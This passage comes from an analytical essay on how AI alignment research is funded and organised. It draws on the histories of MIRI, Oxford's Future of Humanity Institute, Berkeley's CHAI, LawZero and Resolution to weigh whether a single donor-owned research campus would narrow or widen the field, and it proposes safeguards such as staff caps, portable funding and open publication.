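MIRI is independent of any university but has still depended on one major donor. In 2020 about two-thirds of its income came from Moskovitz-backed Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million, which left MIRI well short of its $6 million goal. Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz's gift made up 61% of the $16.3 million total.

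Yet MIRI's own leaders decided when to start the 2017 programme, when to stop it and what to do next. Moskovitz's money supported them before and after they changed their minds about the value of alignment research. A donor who owns a campus can make such decisions directly, as HHMI did in 2026, while one who only makes grants has to wait for the next funding request.

### Inside Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with a three-year grant from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and major donor to Oxford. FHI studied risks to humanity's survival and, from about 2011, increasingly AI. Its researchers didn't have to teach and had two- or three-year contracts. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) estimates that only about 30% were offered an extension. Sandberg, who worked there almost from the beginning, defends the short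 contracts because they let FHI take chances on unusual people.

In its early years, FHI had little unrestricted money, and its researchers took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The latter was the largest grant in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Relying on one sympathetic donor left FHI's researchers freer to choose their own questions than relying on a mixture of smaller funders had, and the institute grew to about 40 staff.

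As part of the university, FHI had an official tie to a large body of students a few minutes away, which neither MIRI nor Janelia had. In 2018 FHI began to offer scholarships to Oxford doctoral students, and it attracted people from law, engineering, computer science, medicine and zoology. It also ran a two-year programme for young researchers, because applicants for its ordinary jobs often seemed too narrow. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that two of these research scholars worked with the alignment researcher Owain Evans on a test of whether AI systems tell the truth, and that major developers still use the test.

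But FHI also had to follow the philosophy faculty's rules, even though most of its researchers were not philosophers. FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines. Staff once counted 308 emails between the approval of a small grant and the moment they could spend it. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and much of the £13.3 million was never spent. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and prospered as an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty said it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

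### Two accounts of the closure

Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. The university's public explanation was much vaguer. A spokesperson quoted in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* said that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. The spokesperson also praised FHI's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

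FHI was partly responsible for its bad relationship with the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to pay for a guest's phone card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter that criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and neglecting the university. Sandberg also concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics.

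In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, and the university suspended him while it investigated. It concluded that August that he did not hold racist views, and it told him the affair had nothing to do with the closure. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the scandal can't have caused it, though it may have left FHI with fewer allies.

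Whoever was more to blame, FHI did not close for lack of a willing donor. An institute inside a university needs continued support from both its funder and its host. If each independently has a 20% chance of withdrawing over some period, the chance that at least one withdraws is 36%. A university can offset this extra risk by giving researchers permanent posts that outlast a grant, but most of FHI's staff had short contracts. Its leaders considered leaving Oxford, as the governance team had, but they valued the university's name. Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

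Oxford didn't protect FHI from intellectual isolation either. Bostrom spent little time with the philosophy faculty, and a professor from another department got the impression that the philosophers thought little of his institute. The faculty could have provided the sceptical scrutiny that a remote campus lacks, but it seems to have given FHI more paperwork than criticism of its ideas. In 2021 FHI moved into a building on the edge of the city that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits, so its researchers, though still employed by Oxford, had lunch with people who already shared many of their concerns.

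Former FHI researchers now work at AI companies, in government and at other institutes, and several of the organisations they started are still running, so the institute's closure did less damage to the field than it might have. They could find other work in the field because no single employer dominated it.

### Students at Berkeley and a new start in Montreal

A university institute can also be much closer to its host than FHI was. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, relies heavily on doctoral students, whom the university's departments admit and examine. One of the first, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was the lead author of a 2016 paper that expressed the centre's main idea mathematically. In the paper, a robot has to help a person without knowing their goal, and learns about it from what they do. Hadfield-Menell later became a professor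 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rohin Shah, another student, went to Google DeepMind, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit.

A campus without students would give up careers like these. The graduates took the centre's ideas to a university, a company and a nonprofit, where they could train others. Russell is also a computer scientist in a computer science department, so his colleagues can judge the centre's work by standards they already use. Being part of a large public university gave the centre students and a secure base, but it still relied on the field's main donor, Open Philanthropy, which provided about $5.5 million to start it.

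LawZero in Montreal is closer to what a donor might build today. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched it as a nonprofit in June 2025 with about $30 million from several donors, including Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. It is trying to develop an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could check the actions of other AI systems. LawZero is a separate organisation, but it grew out of Mila, a Montreal research institute with close ties to the city's universities, so it had academics nearby from the start. At the end of 2026 it is only 18 months old, which is too early to judge it, since MIRI was still hopeful about its own new programme at that age.

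### How far four cases go

FHI's closure shows that a university won't always keep a well-funded institute alive, and MIRI's 2020 announcement shows that a secretive group of like-minded people can admit failure. Four cases are too few to establish how often either happens. One of the two university institutes has closed, but even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying closure rate would run from about 1% to 99%.

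The causes are also hard to separate. MIRI and FHI differed not only in location but in subject, leadership and how much they published. Large language models then transformed the field and would have upset almost any plan from 2017. Insiders wrote much of the record, and institutes that faded are less likely to have left a detailed final report.

None of the four was a donor-owned campus like Janelia. MIRI came closest to having a campus but never bought one, and LawZero has several donors. A host has closed an institute and leaders have abandoned their own programme, but in none of these histories did an owner decide that everyone on a campus should work on something else.

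## Would one donor-owned alignment campus narrow the field?

No one appears to have published a plan for an AI alignment campus exactly like Janelia, where one donor owns the site, pays for all the research and employs the researchers. A few proposals come close, and a nonprofit that started in 2026 has some of these features.

The closest proposal is *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It describes an institute for hundreds or thousands of researchers and engineers, in a place safe from global catastrophes, with good housing, food and healthcare. The institute would have enough computing power to compete with leading companies, and would offer their best researchers enough pay and freedom to lure them away from risky work. But the proposal is one paragraph long, includes no budget and doesn't specify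 who would choose the research.

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) gives a much more detailed plan, though for AI governance research. About 14 resident scholars would work away from political capitals on a budget of about $12 million a year. The donor would provide an irrevocable endowment and then have no say in the research. Others have called for a "CERN for AI", a shared project named after the European particle physics laboratory. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, supports the idea but thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has written a detailed plan.

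The nearest real case is Resolution, a new organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small organisation that applies pure mathematics to neural networks. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in one large office in Berkeley. Coefficient doesn't own Resolution but is its only funder for now. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

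### The case that a campus would narrow the field

Alignment has few experienced researchers, and a campus would need many of them. Resolution's founders admit that funders already struggle to spend their money because too few experienced people are available to start new teams, and that Resolution may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people. Resolution can also outbid most of its rivals, since it pays well above what universities and other nonprofits usually offer.

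One estimate put the technical AI safety workforce at 600 people in 2025. If Resolution reaches 80 staff, it will be as large as 13% of that workforce, and a campus with Janelia's 350 scientists would be as large as 58%. Even a small campus could employ a large share of the people who can lead a research agenda. If one in ten of the 600 can do so, a campus that hired 20 of those 60 would have a third of the field's research leaders but only 3% of its workforce.

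Those leaders also train others. If each of the 20 had been mentoring three newcomers a year, the field would lose 60 training places a year unless the campus replaced them. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders concede this may reduce opportunities for beginners. They consider that a real loss, because young researchers have historically brought new ideas to healthy fields.

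A campus can also reduce the number of independent groups. Resolution brought together people from two organisations that could previously have checked each other's work from outside. Some of its founders came from the government team that had been running the Alignment Project, so people who had been helping many small teams moved to one large one.

The largest employer in a small field will probably also influence people who never work there. Students will learn the methods that could get them a job on the campus, and other funders may treat its choice of subjects as expert advice. *The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice* found signs of such an effect in 65,000 grants from British and Danish funders. The best-funded researchers mostly worked on topics that were already the most successful at attracting money, and private funders' priorities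 matched the research that public councils supported. This doesn't prove that funders copied one another, since they may all have recognised the same promising subjects. But if they do copy, a bad choice by the campus would also affect what many other funders support.

### The case that a campus would widen the field

A campus could also support work that nobody else will pay for. Resolution's founders believe that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. They think researchers who join a company to try something different get drawn into urgent work on its current models. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution's research, has worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, so he knows these pressures well. But he and his colleagues were recruiting for an alternative, which gave them a reason to stress the companies' faults.

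Resolution wants reasons to expect a superintelligent system to be safe before anyone trains it. One idea is to train AI systems by having them debate each other so that a judge can spot mistakes. A theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy in such a debate. That proof would be of little use if ordinary training never led the systems to that strategy, and checking this takes an expert in how neural networks learn. Resolution therefore wants both kinds of expert in the same building. The Paris laboratory moves support this part of the plan, since sharing a building mainly helped laboratories that had not been reading the same literature.

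Every alternative to a campus has a drawback. A company may want results it can use in its next model, and a university researcher with a short grant may have nothing to show at renewal. A small nonprofit may have good theorists but no money for engineers to test their ideas on large models. A campus with its own money could pay for all of these people and keep paying them after alignment research went out of fashion. It would also be freer than a company's safety team to say publicly that alignment was going badly.

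The argument about scarce people is weaker if the campus recruits from outside the field. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. If a campus attracted 40 more mathematicians like him, the field would gain 40 researchers and no other alignment group would lose any. But they would need time to learn the subject, and probably help from experienced people, who are already scarce.

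### Whose money pays for it

How a new campus affects the concentration of funding depends heavily on who pays for it. Suppose a field receives $100 million a year, $60 million from its largest funder and $10 million from each of four others. The squares of their shares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, so the effective number of funders is 1/0.40, or 2.5. Now suppose somebody adds a campus that costs $33.3 million a year, a quarter of the new total.

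If a new donor pays, that donor has 25% of the funding, the largest funder's share falls to 45%, and the other four have 7.5% each. The squares of these shares add up to 0.2875, and the effective number of funders rises to about 3.5. If the largest funder pays with extra money, its share rises to 70% and the effective number falls to about 2.0. The same campus, with the same staff and subjects, can therefore make funding more or less concentrated depending on who pays.

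| Who pays for the campus | Largest funder's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no campus) | 60% | 2.5 |
| A new donor | 45% | 3.5 |
| All five funders, in equal parts | 50% | 3.2 |
| One of the four smaller funders | 45% | 3.1 |
| The largest funder, with extra money | 70% | 2.0 |
| The largest funder, by cutting $25 million of its grants | 60% | 2.5 |

In the last case the field's total stays at $100 million and the effective number of funders doesn't change, but fewer people choose what to study. Suppose each $1 million originally supported a separate group that picked its own subject. The same formula applied to the groups gives an effective number of 100. If the largest funder closes 25 of them to pay for a campus where one director picks every subject, the number falls to 14. If five directors split the campus's money equally and choose independently, it falls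 only to 50.

Resolution has adopted something like the second arrangement. A few research directors will have substantial freedom over their teams' subjects, culture and hiring. They all report to Irving, though, so their independence depends partly on how often he overrules them.

The formula can also overstate the narrowing. If a new donor pays for a campus with one director, the effective number of people choosing subjects falls from 100 to 15, even though all 100 existing groups keep their money and the field gains a new line of work. The number falls only because the campus is so much bigger than the other groups. Its size would be a problem if it hired people away from those groups or influenced what they studied, but otherwise the field would lose nothing.

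New donors are becoming more likely. In September 2026, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimated that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has since done so. The OpenAI Foundation also plans to support basic research on making AI models safe. Either source could pay for a campus without taking money from Coefficient's existing grantees.

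Donors who got rich from the same companies are less independent than they look. If five of them hold mostly AI shares, a fall in share prices could make all five cut their giving in the same year, and the effective number of funders would not have shown that risk. Stan similarly argues that funding for organisations that scrutinise AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A campus would be especially exposed because it has to pay salaries and running costs every year, whereas a donor who makes grants can more easily approve fewer of them until prices recover.

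### Sixty more investigators or a campus

HHMI faced a similar choice in 2001, when it decided to build Janelia instead of adding 60 investigators at universities. Rubin and O'Shea write that HHMI wanted to diversify its approach to scientific progress. It kept all 300 investigators, and Janelia took just under 15% of its budget in 2019. HHMI was therefore adding a small experiment to a large programme in which scientists across the country chose their own subjects.

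Janelia was a small part of American biology. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had a budget of $28.4 billion in 2007, about 350 times the $80 million a year that Janelia cost early on. If HHMI chose the wrong subjects, hardly anyone outside the campus would have lost money as a result.

HHMI's investigator programme has produced better evidence than Janelia has. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI funded most of them for five years to do any research they liked. Their first review was lenient, and anyone who failed a review received two more years of support. NIH grants were usually shorter, paid for a specific project and were hard to renew after a failure.

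Because HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, Azoulay and his colleagues compared its appointees with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prize winners whose records made an HHMI appointment look likely, and left out 49 scientists from the two groups who had no good match. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

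HHMI's support raised the number of papers scientists published by 39%, and nearly doubled the number that ranked in the most-cited 1%. It also raised by 35% the number of papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their own earlier work. This pattern fits scientists taking more risks, and is hard to explain if HHMI simply picked future stars.

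HHMI may still have recognised adventurous scientists before their publications showed that they were adventurous. Its investigators also had more money than the NIH's scientists, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. Azoulay and his colleagues warn that the programme might not work as well for scientists with more modest records, or if HHMI had to review many more candidates.

Even so, the study supports much of the founders' argument for Janelia. Patient funding that tolerates failure seems to make good scientists bolder, but the scientists in this study worked at universities, surrounded by students and by colleagues from other fields. The 73 investigators trained 83 people who later won early-career prizes of their own, an average of 1.1 each, compared with 0.2 for the other group. The best students may have sought out HHMI's laboratories, but they would not have had that choice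 on a campus with few students.

A donor who wants braver alignment research could therefore give 60 people five years of flexible funding wherever they work. The donor would choose only the people, who would then choose their own subjects. A campus would have to offer something that individual awards can't, such as large teams of engineers, shared equipment or secure access to a company's models.

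### Large grants or many small ones

Research on grants mostly favours spreading money more widely. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) counted the papers, citations and most successful articles of Canadian university researchers in three disciplines over four years. Researchers with larger grants had somewhat more impact, but each extra dollar added less impact. Those who also had money from a second federal agency were no more productive than those without it.

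*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* examined which grants in biology and medicine led to work on topics that later took off. Individual researchers produced more of this work when they had larger grants. But for a given total budget, small grants to many people, including those without outstanding records, produced the most. This may be because a wider range of people tried more varied materials and methods.

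In *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) review this literature and find diminishing returns in most studies. They also explain why smaller grants are not always better. A telescope or supercomputer is useless if only a tenth of it is funded, and a group may need a minimum size before its members can combine their skills. No randomized comparison of large and small grants has settled the question, and citations are a poor measure of research value.

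These studies compare individual grant-holders, so they are less relevant to a campus than they appear. A professor with five large grants has to supervise more people and may do it badly, but a campus can spend the same money on 20 small groups with separate leaders, as Janelia does. The evidence counts more against giving one director an enormous team than against housing several teams together.

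The Alignment Project is an example of spreading alignment funding across many grants. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 awards, the fund stood at £27 million, so the average award was at most about £450,000, or $600,000. Resolution's $160 million would pay for more than 260 grants of that size. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company gave the project $7.5 million because it believes no single organisation can make advanced AI safe for everyone.

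But someone would have to find and assess 260 good projects, and the field is short of people who can do that. Dozens of small teams would also struggle to pay for the engineers and security that Resolution considers necessary. A donor could fund both a campus and separate projects, as HHMI did. If Coefficient limited a campus to 15% of the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026, the campus could still spend $150 million a year, more than Janelia's annual budget when it had about 600 employees.

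### How alignment differs from biology

Janelia cost about $500 million to build, and much of its appeal comes from facilities that a scientist has to visit, such as fish tanks, electron microscopes and sterile rooms. But most alignment research needs only an office and a connection to computers that can be hundreds of miles away. A donor can therefore share expensive computers with researchers everywhere, and a group that leaves a campus can start work elsewhere within days if somebody gives it computing time.

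Transformer reported that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university department can afford. Resolution plans to run existing models on a large scale and do small and medium-sized experiments, not train leading models. A donor could buy the computing for this work for university groups too, although a large organisation may get more use out of it because it can hire engineers to build shared tools.

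Access to the best models is probably the strongest practical argument for a single site. Companies now keep some of their most advanced models private for long periods. Resolution expects them to share these models, if at all, only with organisations that have strong security, which one campus could afford but 60 separate groups could not each afford. But a company could also withdraw its model, so a campus that relied on it for experiments might hesitate to publish something the company disliked.

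Alignment researchers also expect to have less time than Janelia's founders did. Janelia took seven years to go from a napkin sketch to its opening. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they got their grant six weeks after their first conversation with Coefficient. A donor who agrees with them would have to rent offices, because a new campus might open too late to be useful.

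Short timelines also make frequent contact more valuable. With three years left, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months will do so six times, while colleagues who meet every week will do so about 150 times. But a field with little time may not recover from a shared mistake, which makes it more important for somebody to try another approach from the start.

The advantages of patient funding might come too late. HHMI's investigators began to outperform the comparison group only four or five years after their appointment. A donor who expects superintelligence in three years can't count on the same benefit, although alignment experiments are usually much faster than biological ones.

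AI systems now do part of the work that junior researchers used to do. Resolution notes that rapid improvement in coding agents from late 2025 made it feasible to automate experiments, and that AI has settled a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It plans to use AI for mathematics and experiments while people decide which theorems and experiments are worth the effort. If that works, an alignment campus would lose less by having few students than a biology campus does.

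A campus that takes no beginners would still miss their questions, and it could worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. Resolution's founders believe people learn to judge what is worth studying through long experience and close mentoring. Beginners traditionally get that experience by running experiments for someone else. If AI runs the experiments and the best mentors work on a campus without beginners, few people will be ready to replace those mentors. This matters less if AI systems soon acquire good judgement themselves, but a donor can't be sure when they will.

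Automation could also lead separate groups to make the same mistakes. Two laboratories on different continents are less independent if they ask the same model to suggest hypotheses and check proofs. Resolution intends to have models from different families check each other's work. That should help whether or not the researchers share a building, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so the checks will probably miss some errors.

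### Safeguards

A donor who builds a campus could limit its size. In the funding example, a campus paid for by a new donor makes funding less concentrated until the campus reaches 29% of the total. Growth beyond that makes funding more concentrated again, and above 57% the field depends more on one funder than it did with no campus. If the largest funder pays for the campus with extra money, a campus of any size makes funding more concentrated, because that funder's share rises from the first dollar.

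Limiting a campus's staff would probably protect the field better than limiting its budget. Janelia's annual budget of $130 million would be only 7% of the philanthropic money expected for AI safety in 2026, but its 350 scientists would be far more than 7% of the researchers. A campus limited to a tenth of the 2025 workforce could employ 60 people, which is within the range that Resolution is planning. There should also be a separate limit on senior researchers, since the campus could otherwise fill most of its 60 places with people who had been leading other groups.

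According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, Bruce Alberts argued in 1985 that biology should cap the money any one investigator receives, because each person can manage only so much research well. Gigerenzer and colleagues warn that low caps can rule out expensive projects and discourage the best scientists. A campus's donor could reduce these problems by letting successful groups leave and supporting their growth elsewhere.

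Bringing in several donors would protect the campus if one lost interest, and Resolution hopes to do this after it has shown some success. Donors with shares in the same AI companies would provide less protection than donors with different investments. If the donors all sit on one board and have to agree, they may reject anything unusual. Letting each donor support a different research director would encourage more varied research, though the campus would no longer have a single owner.

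An endowment like Wallsten's would prevent the donor from changing its mind, as HHMI did when it ended Janelia's 15-year programmes early. But at 4% annual spending, Wallsten's institute would need an endowment of $300 million, and a campus with Janelia's budget would need $3.25 billion. An endowment would also prevent anyone outside from forcing a badly run campus to improve by withholding money. It makes most sense for a small institute, whose mistakes would do the field little harm.

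Outside reviewers could question the leadership's taste without taking over the campus. In HHMI's investigator programme, for example, each scientist submitted five papers and a short plan, then defended them before eminent researchers from outside HHMI. The scientists got detailed advice, and the process took six weeks. An alignment campus would have trouble finding reviewers who understood the work but didn't hope for a job or a grant from its leaders. It could ask mathematicians and computer scientists from other fields, who might miss technical points but would be less likely to share the campus's assumptions.

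Reviewers are less reliable at choosing between good proposals. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite evidence that NIH panels could identify roughly the best 2% of grants, but that their scores for the next 18% barely predicted later success. Some funders therefore leave part of the decision to chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council has reviewers check whether an early-stage proposal is workable and could transform its subject, then picks at random from those that pass. A campus could fill a few posts this way. The director would still choose most of the staff, but could not keep out every idea the leadership disliked.

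Portable funding is especially promising for alignment because researchers have little equipment to move. Janelia's best departing scientists could compete to keep HHMI's support at another institution. An alignment campus could promise each researcher two years of salary and computing time that they could take anywhere, including to a competitor. Researchers would then be freer to object to a bad decision, and the campus would have to treat them well to keep them. The promise should be in each researcher's contract, since the donor might otherwise drop it along with the research programme. It would not guarantee access to a company's private models, because the company could refuse access to a researcher's new employer.

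Joint degrees with a university would bring in students the campus did not choose and professors who could question its work. A site in Berkeley could arrange this far more easily than one in open country. But a doctorate takes five or six years, which is too long for people who expect superintelligence in three. A campus could also offer two-year posts to young researchers with their own agendas, as Resolution's founders suggest for the field as a whole. Those posts would add more variety if someone other than the campus's senior staff selected the researchers.

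Resolution has also set aside a small part of its grant to pass on to other alignment groups. This could help teams that Coefficient doesn't know about, and share some of the money that large organisations attract. It would also give Resolution influence over groups that might otherwise criticise or compete with it. A campus that wants to support its rivals could have an independent panel distribute the money.

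Open publication is the easiest safeguard, and the others depend on it, because outsiders can't correct work they haven't seen. Resolution plans to publish quickly by default, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm. A campus should also publish its failures, because the field lost such lessons when MIRI kept its main programme secret. However, companies may share their private models only with organisations that keep secrets. Resolution's founders admit they don't yet know how far they can share their automation tools if they also want the most advanced models.
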